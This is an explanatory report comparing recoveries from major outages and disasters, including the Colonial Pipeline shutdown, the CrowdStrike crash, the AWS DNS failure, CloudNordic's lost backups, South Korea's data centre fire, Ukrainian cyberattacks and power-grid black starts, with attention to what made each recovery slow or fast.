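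Billing better explains how long the shutdown lasted than why it began. A control room supervisor stopped the line under a general safety rule within about an hour of the ransom note's discovery, which left little time to consider billing. That timeline comes from Colonial, which had an obvious interest in the safety explanation. Colonial also carries other companies' fuel in shared pipes, so losing the records of who owns which batch would disrupt deliveries as well as billing. Blount partly conceded the critics' point when he said the company needed to repair "critical IT systems" before it could restart the pipeline.

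Colonial chose to close the pipeline, but the closure became, in part, an outage that staff could not end at will. Later evidence on whether the pipeline could run without billing systems is mixed. Fuel kept flowing when the customers' booking system failed for a few hours on May 18, and for nearly four weeks while seven finance systems were down. But the finance systems may have been minor, and a few hours without booking records is easier to manage than a week.

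If lost days are all that matter, Blount's 1 percent risk justifies a certain outage of five and a half days only if the alternative would have lasted more than 550 days. At a 10 percent risk, the threshold is 55 days. Blount was probably not offering a real estimate, and this calculation leaves out burst pipes, spilled fuel and deaths, any of which could follow if an intruder controlled the pumps. It also counts the whole outage, although the supervisor was choosing only to stop, and Colonial could reconsider as it learned more. Stopping for a few hours does little harm because terminals hold stocks. The decision to stop is therefore easier to defend than each later decision to stay shut, about which Colonial has published much less.

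Colonial might have avoided the shutdown with better preparation. If it had been able to show quickly that nothing could pass from the office network to the control network, it might have cut the connection and kept pumping. After the attack it hired Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial control systems, partly to improve the separation between the two networks.

### What doubt added and what stopping early saved

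When Blount testified a month after the attack, Mandiant had found no evidence that DarkSide had reached the control systems, and investigators have reported none since. The group does not usually attack such systems. But Blount thought the company probably went days without knowing whether the attackers had reached them. The attack on office computers therefore helped to stop the pipeline even though, as far as anyone knows, the attackers never got into its controls.

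Nobody outside Colonial can say how much of the five-and-a-half-day shutdown was due to uncertainty about whether the pipeline was safe to run. Technicians were restoring business computers from backups while others scanned for malware and inspected the pipe. If the restoration took longest, faster checks would not have restarted the pipeline sooner.

Stopping early may also have shortened the outage. Blount credits the quick response with keeping the malware from spreading. Disconnecting the networks would have done that, but Colonial could not safely pump fuel without a view of its control systems, so it had to stop the pumps too. If the ransomware had reached those systems, technicians might have had to rebuild control equipment along thousands of miles of pipe, while the local lines that ran by hand carried only a little of the fuel. At Maersk, the malware had spread within minutes, before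 anyone could cut the network. Colonial's staff may have acted in time, or DarkSide may never have tried to reach the pumps, in which case stopping early made no difference.

Each search that finds no intruder makes it less likely that one is present but cannot rule it out, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Colonial restarted while Mandiant was still investigating and before anyone knew how the attackers had obtained the password.

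## Repairing computers by hand in the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause was clear within hours, whereas Colonial's managers had spent days trying to find out whether intruders had reached their pipeline's controls. CrowdStrike replaced the file 78 minutes after sending it, but getting nearly all the machines working again took more than a week because somebody had to go to many of them and delete the file by hand.

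### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the part that runs on each machine, works partly inside the kernel, the core of Windows. The sensor loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that tries to start first. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel stops the whole machine and brings up a blue screen.

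Customers could run a sensor one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would find the bugs first. But they could not delay the small files that CrowdStrike sent out between versions to tell the sensor what new attack techniques to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company released a feature that compared activity on a machine with a list of 21 items, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every file sent for this feature accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never looked for it. The automated tests also accepted any value there. On July 19 a new file required a specific value for the 21st item. The program that checks files before release also assumed 21 items, so it approved the file. The sensor then tried to read an item that did not exist,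 and Windows crashed.

Only Windows machines that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC could receive the file, so a laptop in London that stayed off until breakfast was safe. But a company's main and backup servers were usually both running at that hour, and if both had Falcon security software, both crashed from the same cause, a common-mode failure.

CrowdStrike's analysis concluded that the company should have released such files in stages, and it now does. The outage crashed 8.5 million machines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). If the first stage had covered 1 percent of machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

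### Why the corrected file did not arrive

A crashed computer restarted, loaded the sensor, read the bad file and crashed again. To get the corrected file, it had to connect to the internet and download it before the next crash. CrowdStrike therefore first advised restarting, in the hope that the download would finish in time. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) strongly recommended plugging in a network cable before restarting, because a computer gets online considerably faster that way than over Wi-Fi.

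If the computer crashed again, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave these steps:

1. Start the computer in safe mode or the Windows recovery environment, which are limited versions of Windows that don't load the sensor.
2. Open the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows driver files.
3. Delete the file whose name begins with "C-00000291".
4. Restart normally.

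The repair takes a practised technician a few minutes. But a computer that crashes at start-up can't follow instructions sent over a network, so a person had to be at the keyboard. Some of the machines were in locked server rooms, and others were laptops in employees' homes. CrowdStrike published a video to help remote workers fix their own laptops.

Disk encryption made the job slower. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a disk so that a thief can't read it. Normally a chip in the computer supplies the key at startup, but in the recovery environment BitLocker can ask for a 48-digit recovery key, which is different for every disk. Companies often store these keys in the identity directory or in the software they use to manage their computers, and CrowdStrike's guidance covered seven products in which a company might have stored them. If the servers holding the keys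 had also crashed, technicians had to repair those servers first, much as Maersk had to restore its directory before almost anything else.

Some companies could not find their BitLocker keys. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes a method that CrowdStrike published on July 20 and called experimental. The user let the computer crash repeatedly until a recovery screen appeared, then typed commands that made it start in safe mode without the key.

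Virtual servers, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, were easier to repair remotely. Administrators could detach the virtual disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and reattach the disk to the original server. They could also restore the server from a copy saved before 04:09, but this lost any data added after the copy was made.

On July 21 Microsoft released a program that put the repair on a USB stick. According to CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024), the technician plugged in the stick, chose it from the start-up menu and entered the BitLocker key if the computer asked for it. The program then found and removed the faulty file. This reduced typing and mistakes, but someone still had to visit each machine.

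CrowdStrike introduced its own automated techniques on July 22. By the next day it had added the bad file to its central list of known threats, so that a crashing computer with a strong connection might remove the file before it crashed again. This was the closest thing to a central repair, but it came four days after the fault and did not help computers that could not get online.

### Why it did not take months

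The repair formula gives a rough total of 2.1 million hours of work for 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each. That is five eight-hour days for more than 50,000 people. CrowdStrike could not have supplied that many people, but its customers had their own technicians, who could all work at once. Some machines also recovered with just a restart.

The repair was also much smaller than at Maersk, where staff had to reinstall everything. A computer that crashed in July 2024 still had its programs, its data and its place in the identity directory, so removing one file was enough to fix it.

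CrowdStrike announced on the first day that the crashes were not a cyberattack, and any machine that came online after 05:27 was unaffected. Technicians could repair a server and put it back to work immediately, without the search for hidden access that NIST's guidance recommends after a break-in.

Criminals tried to exploit the confusion. Thousands of people were looking for instructions online, often on a second device, and some had never repaired a computer before. CrowdStrike's researchers found a fake recovery manual and fake repair programs that installed malware.

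### What the recovery figures measure

CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors in contact with its systems to the number before the update. More than 97 percent were online by 5 p.m. Pacific time on July 24, just under six days after the faulty release, and about 99 percent were online by the same hour on July 29, just under eleven days after the release. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, dated the 97 percent to July 25. Both dates probably refer to the same count, because 5 p.m. on the US west coast is midnight in UTC.

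The count normally moves by about 1 percent from week to week, so it cannot distinguish 99 percent from a full recovery. It is less informative about the worst days, because the first percentage was reported after most of the work was done.

The percentages also cover all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If Falcon was running on 25 million Windows computers and 3 percent were missing on July 24, that would be 750,000 machines, or almost 9 percent of the 8.5 million that had crashed. The recovery rate among crashed machines would then be 91 percent, not 97.

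An online sensor also doesn't prove that the business using the computer has recovered. A repaired server may depend on another that is still down, or employees may have days of missed work to enter. Sensor counts can understate recovery too, because a company that removed Falcon would look like one whose computers were still broken.

### Hospitals seen from outside

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) independently measured the outage at American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. They used a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals. It contacted the hospitals' public internet addresses at regular intervals from outside their networks and recorded which ones answered.

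They scanned each hospital's range of addresses every three hours and counted the replies, recording an outage if the count differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the interfaces that outside programs use to request patient records. If an interface did not answer, they counted it as down until it did.

Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34 percent) showed a disruption right after the CrowdStrike update. The researchers then identified what the disrupted services did, mostly by visiting their web pages and reading the code. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly affected patients, including services for fetal monitoring, medical images and staff access to records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules. More than half either were irrelevant to patients, such as donation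 pages, or could not be identified.

Most of the disruptions were short. In the address scans, 58 percent ended within 6 hours and about 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. Tully and colleagues describe these as percentages of services, but the underlying numbers, 321 and 43, fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the scans detected, so they are probably counts of hospitals. Outages of the patient record interfaces were similarly short, with a median of 5.1 hours among the 52 hospital organisations affected.

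The scans could not show whether an unresponsive server was running Falcon, so some of the 759 hospitals may have had other problems that day. Such problems can explain only a small part of the record interface outages, since the researchers counted 128 on July 19, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks. They published no such comparison for the address scans, which found most of the hospitals.

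A larger problem is that the scans covered only systems that face the internet. Hospital technicians had good reason to repair those early, so a ward could still have had dead computers at the nurses' desk long after the hospital's servers were back. Most of the data also came from hospitals that use one company's record system, Epic, and the study did not measure harm to patients. It is good evidence that hospital servers came back quickly, but weaker evidence about when hospitals were back to normal. Staff at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had to bring electronic records up to date after the outage ended, according to Healthcare Brew.

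Hospitals take much longer to recover from attacks than they did from the CrowdStrike outage. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the outage in health care, reports that hospitals forced onto fallback procedures by a successful attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. That figure measures how long staff worked without their normal systems, whereas Tully and colleagues measured how long servers did not respond, so the ratio of the two is not meaningful. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that recovery takes much more work when the cause is hostile.

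### Why Delta took five days

Several large U.S. airlines stopped flying on the morning of July 19. American Airlines had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 of its mainline flights the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. On July 22, Delta cancelled about a fifth of its flights, American cancelled 1 percent, and United had cancelled none by mid-morning, according to Axios' *Delta struggles to recover after industrywide airline meltdown* (2024).

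The outage was close to a natural experiment because the same fault hit similar companies at the same hour. But the airlines had different computers, and people have since argued about which difference mattered.

Delta's explanation is that it relied more on Windows. The airline said that 60 percent of its most important applications, including their backups, ran on Windows, and that its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, more than any other airline. After the repairs, it also had to get the applications working together again.

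The number of servers can explain why Delta's recovery started slowly, but it does not easily explain a fifth day of disruption. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta's information chief, Rahul Samant, named two applications that were especially hard to restart, one that managed traffic at the airline's Atlanta hub and one that assigned pilots and flight attendants to flights. By Sunday, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the crew system could not process the unprecedented number of changes, according to Skift (2024). The system was apparently running by then but overwhelmed.

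A crew system has to match people to flights while respecting the rules on rest. When an airline cancels a flight from Atlanta to Seattle, the crew stays in Atlanta, and the flight it was due to work out of Seattle needs another crew, which may be stuck somewhere else. Pilots who wait too long at an airport reach their legal limit and can't fly, and aircraft miss their overnight maintenance, according to View from the Wing's *Green Shoots*. Each cancellation creates more changes for the system to process, so the queue can keep growing even when every computer works. Crew scheduling was the last Delta system to be fixed (Travel Weekly, *Delta's operations are approaching normal*).

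Southwest Airlines had a similar collapse in December 2022, after a winter storm rather than a faulty update. This supports the view that an airline's crew-scheduling system can turn a one-day disruption into a week of cancellations, whatever the original cause.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft put more of the blame on Delta. CrowdStrike said that Kurtz had personally offered Bastian help and got no response. Bastian said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune reported both accounts). A lawyer for Microsoft wrote in August 2024 that Delta had apparently not modernised its technology as its competitors had, and that its crew system ran mainly on other companies' products. Delta disputed this and pointed to its large spending on technology.

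All three companies were preparing for a possible lawsuit, so their statements deserve some suspicion, but they conflict less than they seem to. The Windows repairs probably delayed the crew system's restart, which let the backlog grow beyond what the system could clear quickly. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much the repairs and the backlog each contributed, such as when each server came back or how many changes an hour the crew system could process.

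### The money and the lawsuit

Delta put its loss at about $500 million. Its securities filing, quoted by Board Cybersecurity (2024), estimated $170 million in extra expenses, mostly customer reimbursements and crew costs, and $50 million in fuel savings. Together, these figures would put lost revenue at about $380 million.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, and that much of the lawsuit could go ahead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* said the same ruling dismissed most of the case, because the judge threw out claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission.

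CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit damages on any surviving claims to less than $10 million. The gross negligence claim matters because courts are often reluctant to let a contract limit liability for gross negligence. CrowdStrike told investors in its filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence and that it could not estimate its possible loss. The case was still pending in June 2026.

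The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta, partly to learn why it had recovered more slowly than other airlines. The department closed the case in November 2025 without seeking penalties, and the closure became public the following June (Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026)). In its statement, the department said that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help, but it did not explain the slow recovery.

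### One operator repairing for everyone

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a large outage in October 2025 that unfolded differently. AWS rents out computing power and storage, and thousands of websites and apps depend on its data centres in northern Virginia. Late on October 19, Pacific time, two automated programs that maintained internet addresses there interfered with each other and left the address of an important database service blank. The database was still working, but other programs could not find it.

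The outage began at 11:48 p.m., according to Amazon. Engineers identified the missing address within an hour and restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes or so, as their computers discarded the blank record and looked up the address again. Amazon's engineers made the repair once, on systems they controlled, so no customer had to visit a machine to delete a file.

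The outage continued after the database came back. AWS's system for starting new virtual servers depended on the database, and it stalled when too much overdue work arrived at once. Engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, but customers could not start new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. The original fault had lasted about two and a half hours, and although engineers could repair it centrally, without visiting each machine, clearing up the backlog took more than eleven.

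CrowdStrike corrected its fault at the source in 78 minutes, faster than Amazon did. It lost far more time afterwards because its update had crashed millions of computers, many of which could then not receive the corrected version. An operator can repair a system centrally only if it still has a working connection to the broken part, and a fault that stops machines from starting usually cuts that connection.

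Relying on one operator has its own disadvantage, because customers cannot make the repair themselves. A CrowdStrike customer with enough technicians could repair its computers on the first day, even if other customers were still waiting. AWS customers had to wait for Amazon unless they had arranged to run their services from another region.

In both outages the engineers knew the cause within about an hour and a half, and it did not come back while they worked, so they could go straight from diagnosis to repair. If a central operator's engineers could not trust their own control systems, the ability to change everything at once would be a danger as well as an advantage, because an intruder might have it too.

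Microsoft has since added a feature to Windows called quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that keeps crashing at start-up connect to the internet from the recovery environment and download a fix. It could have deleted CrowdStrike's file from many machines without anyone visiting them. It works only if the computer has a network connection and someone has worked out the fix, and it can't restore the contents of an erased disk.

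## Lost data and scarce equipment

Technicians could repair computers after the CrowdStrike outage because the faulty update left the rest of their disks intact. Recovery is slower when data or equipment is lost, because someone has to find another copy or build a replacement. In a few cases there was no other copy, and the data was lost permanently.

### Two backups on one network

CloudNordic, a Danish company, ran websites, email and servers for other businesses. At 4 a.m. on August 18, 2023, ransomware encrypted the disks of all its servers and those of its sister company, AzeroCloud. Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* quotes the companies' statement that the attackers also encrypted the primary and secondary backups. The Danish press reported that the attack affected hundreds of businesses.

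The backups were not independent. During a move between data centres, the companies had connected servers from separate networks to the internal network they used to manage everything. From there, the attackers could reach the original data and both backups. A second backup helps if the first one fails, but here anyone who controlled the administration systems controlled all three copies.

The attackers wanted six bitcoins, then worth about $156,000, and the companies said they could not and would not pay. The data still existed in encrypted form, so it was lost partly because the companies did not pay. But paying might not have recovered it, since criminals' decryption tools often work badly.

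According to Hummelmose (2023), most customers lost everything they had stored with CloudNordic. The company set up empty web and mail servers so customers could start again at their old addresses. It suggested they look for copies on their own computers, or for old versions of their pages in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved websites. A customer with its own copy could therefore return within days. The companies' director did not expect any customers to stay.

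### The South Korean data centre fire

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving the batteries away from the computers because a 2022 fire at a private data centre had shown the danger of keeping them together. The fire burned out one computer room, which held 96 government systems, and operators shut down the rest of the centre early the next morning. In total, 709 systems went down, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, a plan for rebuilding the government's computer infrastructure by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026).

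Most of these systems were in undamaged rooms but could not run without cooling. Engineers restored cooling on the lower floors by September 28 and began restarting systems that evening. Cleaners had to remove dust from equipment near the burned room before it could be restarted, and they did not finish one set of storage units until October 17. By October 2, the government had restored only 110 of the 647 systems it then knew to be affected, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

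The official forecast was too optimistic. Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reported that the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems in the burned room by rebuilding them in Daegu. Only 16 systems moved to Daegu, and they came back on December 30, 95 days after the fire. Staff restored the other 693 in Daejeon by November 14.

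An official at the data centre told the committee that restoring backups by hand and obtaining new equipment took much of this time. On October 21 the cabinet approved 152 billion won (about $110 million) for the recovery, most of it for computers. Money for the move to Daegu followed on November 11.

Few systems had a standby, meaning a second set of servers elsewhere that could take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that 4.3 percent of the centre's systems had server standbys and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. In March 2024, one agency asked for a standby for a top-priority system. The data centre replied a month later that it could not build one until the government had settled its policy.

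Standby systems are expensive. For 2026 the government budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems in two places at once, about 16 billion won each. It budgeted 94 billion won to continuously copy only the data of another 121 systems, less than 1 billion won each. When only the data is copied, staff still have to find servers and start the system on them after a disaster, and the government allows one to five days for this.

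Poor planning also delayed the recovery of the most important systems. State auditors found that the centre's manual set no recovery time objectives, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Staff therefore started with the most badly damaged rooms, regardless of which systems they held. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four. A study for the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, compared with the centre's estimate of 59.7 billion. The higher figure includes social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

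Some agencies managed well without their systems. The disease control agency took urgent reports by telephone and had local health centres enter other cases, 3,913 in all, in commercial online forms. When the normal system returned on October 28 and staff loaded the official records, the total for the same period was 4,098. Laboratory results that arrived later probably explain part of the difference.

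### The files nobody could restore

The government did not recover the data on one system, G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files that is unrelated to Google's product. It held 858 terabytes for about 125,000 users, or roughly 7 gigabytes each. An interior ministry official told Asia Business Daily that it was "completely lost". Because G-Drive was cheap, high-capacity storage, the government had not backed it up as it did other systems.

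*A Government Data Center*, a post on the software-failure blog The Daily WTF, quotes the ministry's explanation that G-Drive's structure did not allow external backups. The ministry said most of the centre's other systems had daily copies both on site and at a remote facility. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. Figures from a lawmaker's office cast doubt on the claim of daily backups. All 709 systems returned, which shows that usable copies or replacements existed for nearly everything, but a system can return without its recent records.

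The ministry believes that final reports survived, because officials also filed them in a separate document system. The fire therefore mainly destroyed drafts, notes and reference material. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work only on G-Drive, while officials who kept copies on their own computers lost much less.

### Ukraine's registers and its largest phone company

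Ukraine recovered faster from deliberate attacks. On December 19, 2024, an attack that officials blamed on Russia disabled the justice ministry's registers, about 60 databases recording property, births, marriages, companies and court debts. Diakonov (2024), in *Largest cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers*, reported the hackers' claim that they had destroyed everything they reached, including backups on servers in Poland.

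The next day the prime minister told parliament that the government had backups of every register with data up to December 18. He predicted a quick recovery, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two weeks*. By December 23 technicians had new platforms ready and were about to check the backups, according to Komersant's *Ministry of Justice of Ukraine restores damaged state registers* (2024). They first restored the registers that notaries use for wills and powers of attorney, which were working by December 30. The last registers returned on January 20, 32 days after the attack.

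While the registers were down, officials recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Most property sales had to wait, because only the register could show a buyer that the seller owned the flat and had not mortgaged it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024) reports that notaries then had five business days to enter what they had done offline. On January 20 staff were still adding records from the outage, and notaries had only limited access to the property register, so full recovery came later than the ministry's announcement.

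Ukraine's Ministry of Justice said no data had been lost, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025). Both the ministry and the hackers had reasons to exaggerate. The restored registers show that at least one good copy survived, but officials have not said where it was or whether the copies in Poland were destroyed.

Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, restored its services within about a week of a cyberattack. Hackers knocked out the services early on December 12, 2023, and damaged the company's computer infrastructure. More than half of Ukrainians were customers, and some air raid alert systems stopped working, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's Kyivstar says it is fully operational after cyber attack* (2023). Illia Vitiuk, a senior Ukrainian security official, later said the hackers had wiped thousands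 of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar began restoring calls on the evening of December 13 and had restored mobile internet nationwide two days later, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services* (2023).

On December 19, 99 percent of the base stations in government-controlled territory were working, according to *Kyivstar restores services in all categories* (2023), a statement from Kyivstar's parent company, VEON. The masts and cables had probably survived, which would explain much of the speed of the recovery. Kyivstar has not described the copies from which it rebuilt its servers. Its internal monitoring systems were still broken after every customer service had returned, according to UNN's *Kyivstar has fully restored all its services*. Its president admitted that some subscribers had left.

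| | Surviving copies | First services back | All services back | Permanent data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudNordic | None for most customers | Empty servers within days | Never, with the old data | Most customers' data |
| South Korea | Backups of most systems, none of G-Drive | About 2 days | 95 days | 858 terabytes |
| Ukraine's registers | Backups from the day before | 11 days | 32 days | None, according to the ministry |
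| Kyivstar | Not published | Under 2 days | About a week | None reported |

South Korea's government took three times as long to recover as Ukraine's justice ministry, although it had no intruder to remove. It had to buy replacements for the hardware the fire destroyed, and its staff had far more systems to restore.

### What makes a backup independent

A backup protects data from some dangers but not others. South Korea's remote copies were safe from a fire in Daejeon, but not necessarily from an intruder. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine had good reason to keep copies abroad, where missiles could not reach them. Hackers still claimed to have deleted the ones in Poland. In April 2025, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council announced in *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty* (2025) that the state must also keep backups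 inside the country. The rule is "mandatory (but not exclusive)", so copies can stay abroad as well.

Protecting data from an intruder usually means keeping a copy on a disconnected tape or disk, or on storage where nobody, not even an administrator, can change or delete a file for a fixed period. Maersk's surviving copy of its identity directory was disconnected only because of a power cut. The accounts that manage backups should be in a separate identity directory from everyone else's. An organisation also needs older versions, since an intruder may have been corrupting records for weeks before anyone notices. It needs to practise restoring them too, because a copy that nobody can load in time does not shorten an outage.

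Survey evidence suggests that organisations recover from ransomware faster and at lower cost when their backups survive. Sophos, which sells security products, surveyed 2,974 organisations hit by ransomware in the year before early 2024. When attackers had compromised the backups, 26 percent of organisations recovered fully within a week, compared with 46 percent when the backups survived. The median recovery cost was $3 million in the first group and $375,000 in the second.

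Sophos benefits when customers fear attacks, and its respondents decided for themselves what counted as full recovery. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the backups. Attackers who reach the backups are probably more skilled, or have had more time inside the network, and their victims probably have weaker defences, so recovery would have been slower even with good copies. Finding the intruder and rebuilding the machines also takes time, and more than half of the organisations with surviving backups still needed more than a week.

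The American banking industry set up a shared system called Sheltered Harbor in 2015 to protect against lost data. Every night, each participating bank copies its customers' account records into a common format, encrypts them, and stores them in a vault that nobody can alter and that is cut off from the bank's normal network. If a bank lost its own systems, it could load the records onto a separate platform, possibly with another company's help, so that customers could see their balances and access their money.

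After a cyberattack, a vault could preserve some of the confidence in bank records that kept Irish cheques circulating in 1970. But a nightly copy misses the next day's payments, which staff would have to reconstruct from the records of other banks and merchants. The copy also keeps any errors already in the records. No bank is publicly known to have used its vault in a real emergency, so the recovery time is untested.

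### Firms that closed after an attack

KNP Logistics was a British haulage group whose best-known company, Knights of Old, was 158 years old. A ransomware gang listed KNP as a victim in June 2023, and on September 25 KNP went into administration, a form of insolvency in which outside managers take control. About 730 people lost their jobs. Selling one part of the group, Nelson Distribution, saved about 170 other jobs, according to The Record's *UK logistics firm blames ransomware attack for insolvency, 730 redundancies*.

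The administrators said the attack led to the failure by damaging important systems and financial information, which made it harder for the group to raise the money it urgently needed. An investor is unlikely to lend to a company that can't produce reliable accounts. The administrators also mentioned challenging market conditions, according to Motor Transport's *Cyber attack pushes KNP Logistics into administration with loss of 730 jobs* (2023). The group had already been struggling, and its profit during the pandemic had been its first since 2016.

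Law firm Lewis Silkin's *One cyber incident away from insolvency* (2023) calls the attack the catalyst for KNP's insolvency, which seems right. Without it, KNP might have found its investor and survived, or failed later. A healthier company would probably have survived the same attack. Maersk, which had ample cash and credit, survived losing far more computers.

Lincoln College in Illinois closed in May 2022, after 157 years, and blamed both the pandemic and a ransomware attack the previous December that had locked its student recruitment records. The college had its systems working again by March, but it had already lost much of its recruiting season, and it found that far too few students had enrolled for the autumn.

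Such failures seem to be rare. The Record reports that ransomware compromised data held by more than 700 organisations in Britain in 2022, and Lewis Silkin describes outcomes like KNP's as relatively rare. There must be more cases than are publicly known, since small firms can close without press coverage and some victims never report an attack. Public accounts can also overstate the role of attacks, because companies have a motive to blame criminals for failures that began with their own debts.

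The customers of these organisations had alternatives. Other hauliers could carry KNP's goods, and Lincoln's students could transfer to other colleges.

### How engineers restart a dead power grid

Electricity is harder to replace than a haulage company's services. Most power stations also need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they generate anything. They normally take this power from the grid, so after a total blackout engineers have to restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start.

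Grid operators first check for damage and open switches to divide the dead network into pieces. Then they start the few power stations that can start using their own batteries or diesel generators. Hydroelectric plants suit this because starting one takes little more than opening a gate to let the water through. For example, a 50-megawatt hydroelectric plant might send 15 megawatts along a single line to a gas-fired power station, which uses the power to start and then generates 400 megawatts. Together, the two can then start several others.

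Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks because generation must match demand from second to second. If demand jumps, the generators slow down, and if they slow too much, automatic protection disconnects them and the area loses power again. The jump can be larger than expected because every refrigerator and heater in a town may switch on together. A town that normally uses 10 megawatts might briefly use 20. When several areas are running steadily, engineers match their frequency and voltage and connect them.

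A neighbouring grid that still works can shorten the process of restoring power by supplying electricity at the border. Delay makes restoration harder because many substations and telephone masts depend on batteries that last only hours. Once the batteries are flat, crews have to operate more equipment on site and may have trouble talking to the control room.

### Blackouts that ended in hours

The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, after a voltage surge caused generators to disconnect one after another. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Engineers brought power in from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric plants inside Spain, while Portugal restarted from one hydroelectric and one gas-fired station. Portugal's high-voltage network was restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m., roughly 12 and 16 hours after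 the collapse. Most of the equipment was undamaged, so engineers only had to restart it. Even so, several people died during the blackout, some of them from generator fumes.

Cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid caused shorter outages. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled some of the control equipment, so the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months while they replaced it. In December 2016 another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour, and workers again restored it by hand.

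Neither attack required a black start, because the rest of the Ukrainian grid was still running. Engineers also knew how to work the switches manually, a skill that might be rarer on a more automated network. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the 2016 attackers had also intended to cause physical damage when workers restored the power, but had failed. If so, the short outage is weaker evidence of what a successful attack would do.

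### Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and cut off power to all of the island's electricity customers, about 1.5 million. More than three months later, nearly half of them still had no power. The utility reconnected the last neighbourhoods in August 2018, about 11 months after the storm.

The hurricane had broken tens of thousands of poles and thousands of miles of wire, much of it in mountains that crews could hardly reach. Poles and wire are simple to make, but Puerto Rico had to compete for them with Texas and Florida, which other hurricanes had just hit, and then ship them to the island. The public utility had gone bankrupt in July and had neglected maintenance for years. It did not immediately ask mainland utilities for the help they usually give one another, and a contract with a small private company collapsed amid controversy. Lack of money and poor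 organisation probably lengthened the outage as much as the damage did.

Hospitals and households ran generators, but fuel was scarce, and patients who relied on electrical equipment at home or on refrigerated medicine were in danger. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in the six months after the storm. The estimate covers all the effects of the hurricane, so nobody can say how many would have lived if power had returned in a week.

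### Large transformers and their spares

Transformers are harder to replace than poles. They raise voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, then lower it near customers. The largest weigh hundreds of tons and may have to travel on specially built railway wagons. Manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular site, using a type of steel that few mills produce.

In 2021 an American buyer waited about a year for a power transformer. By mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Demand for electricity had risen, utilities were replacing old equipment, and factories could not expand quickly.

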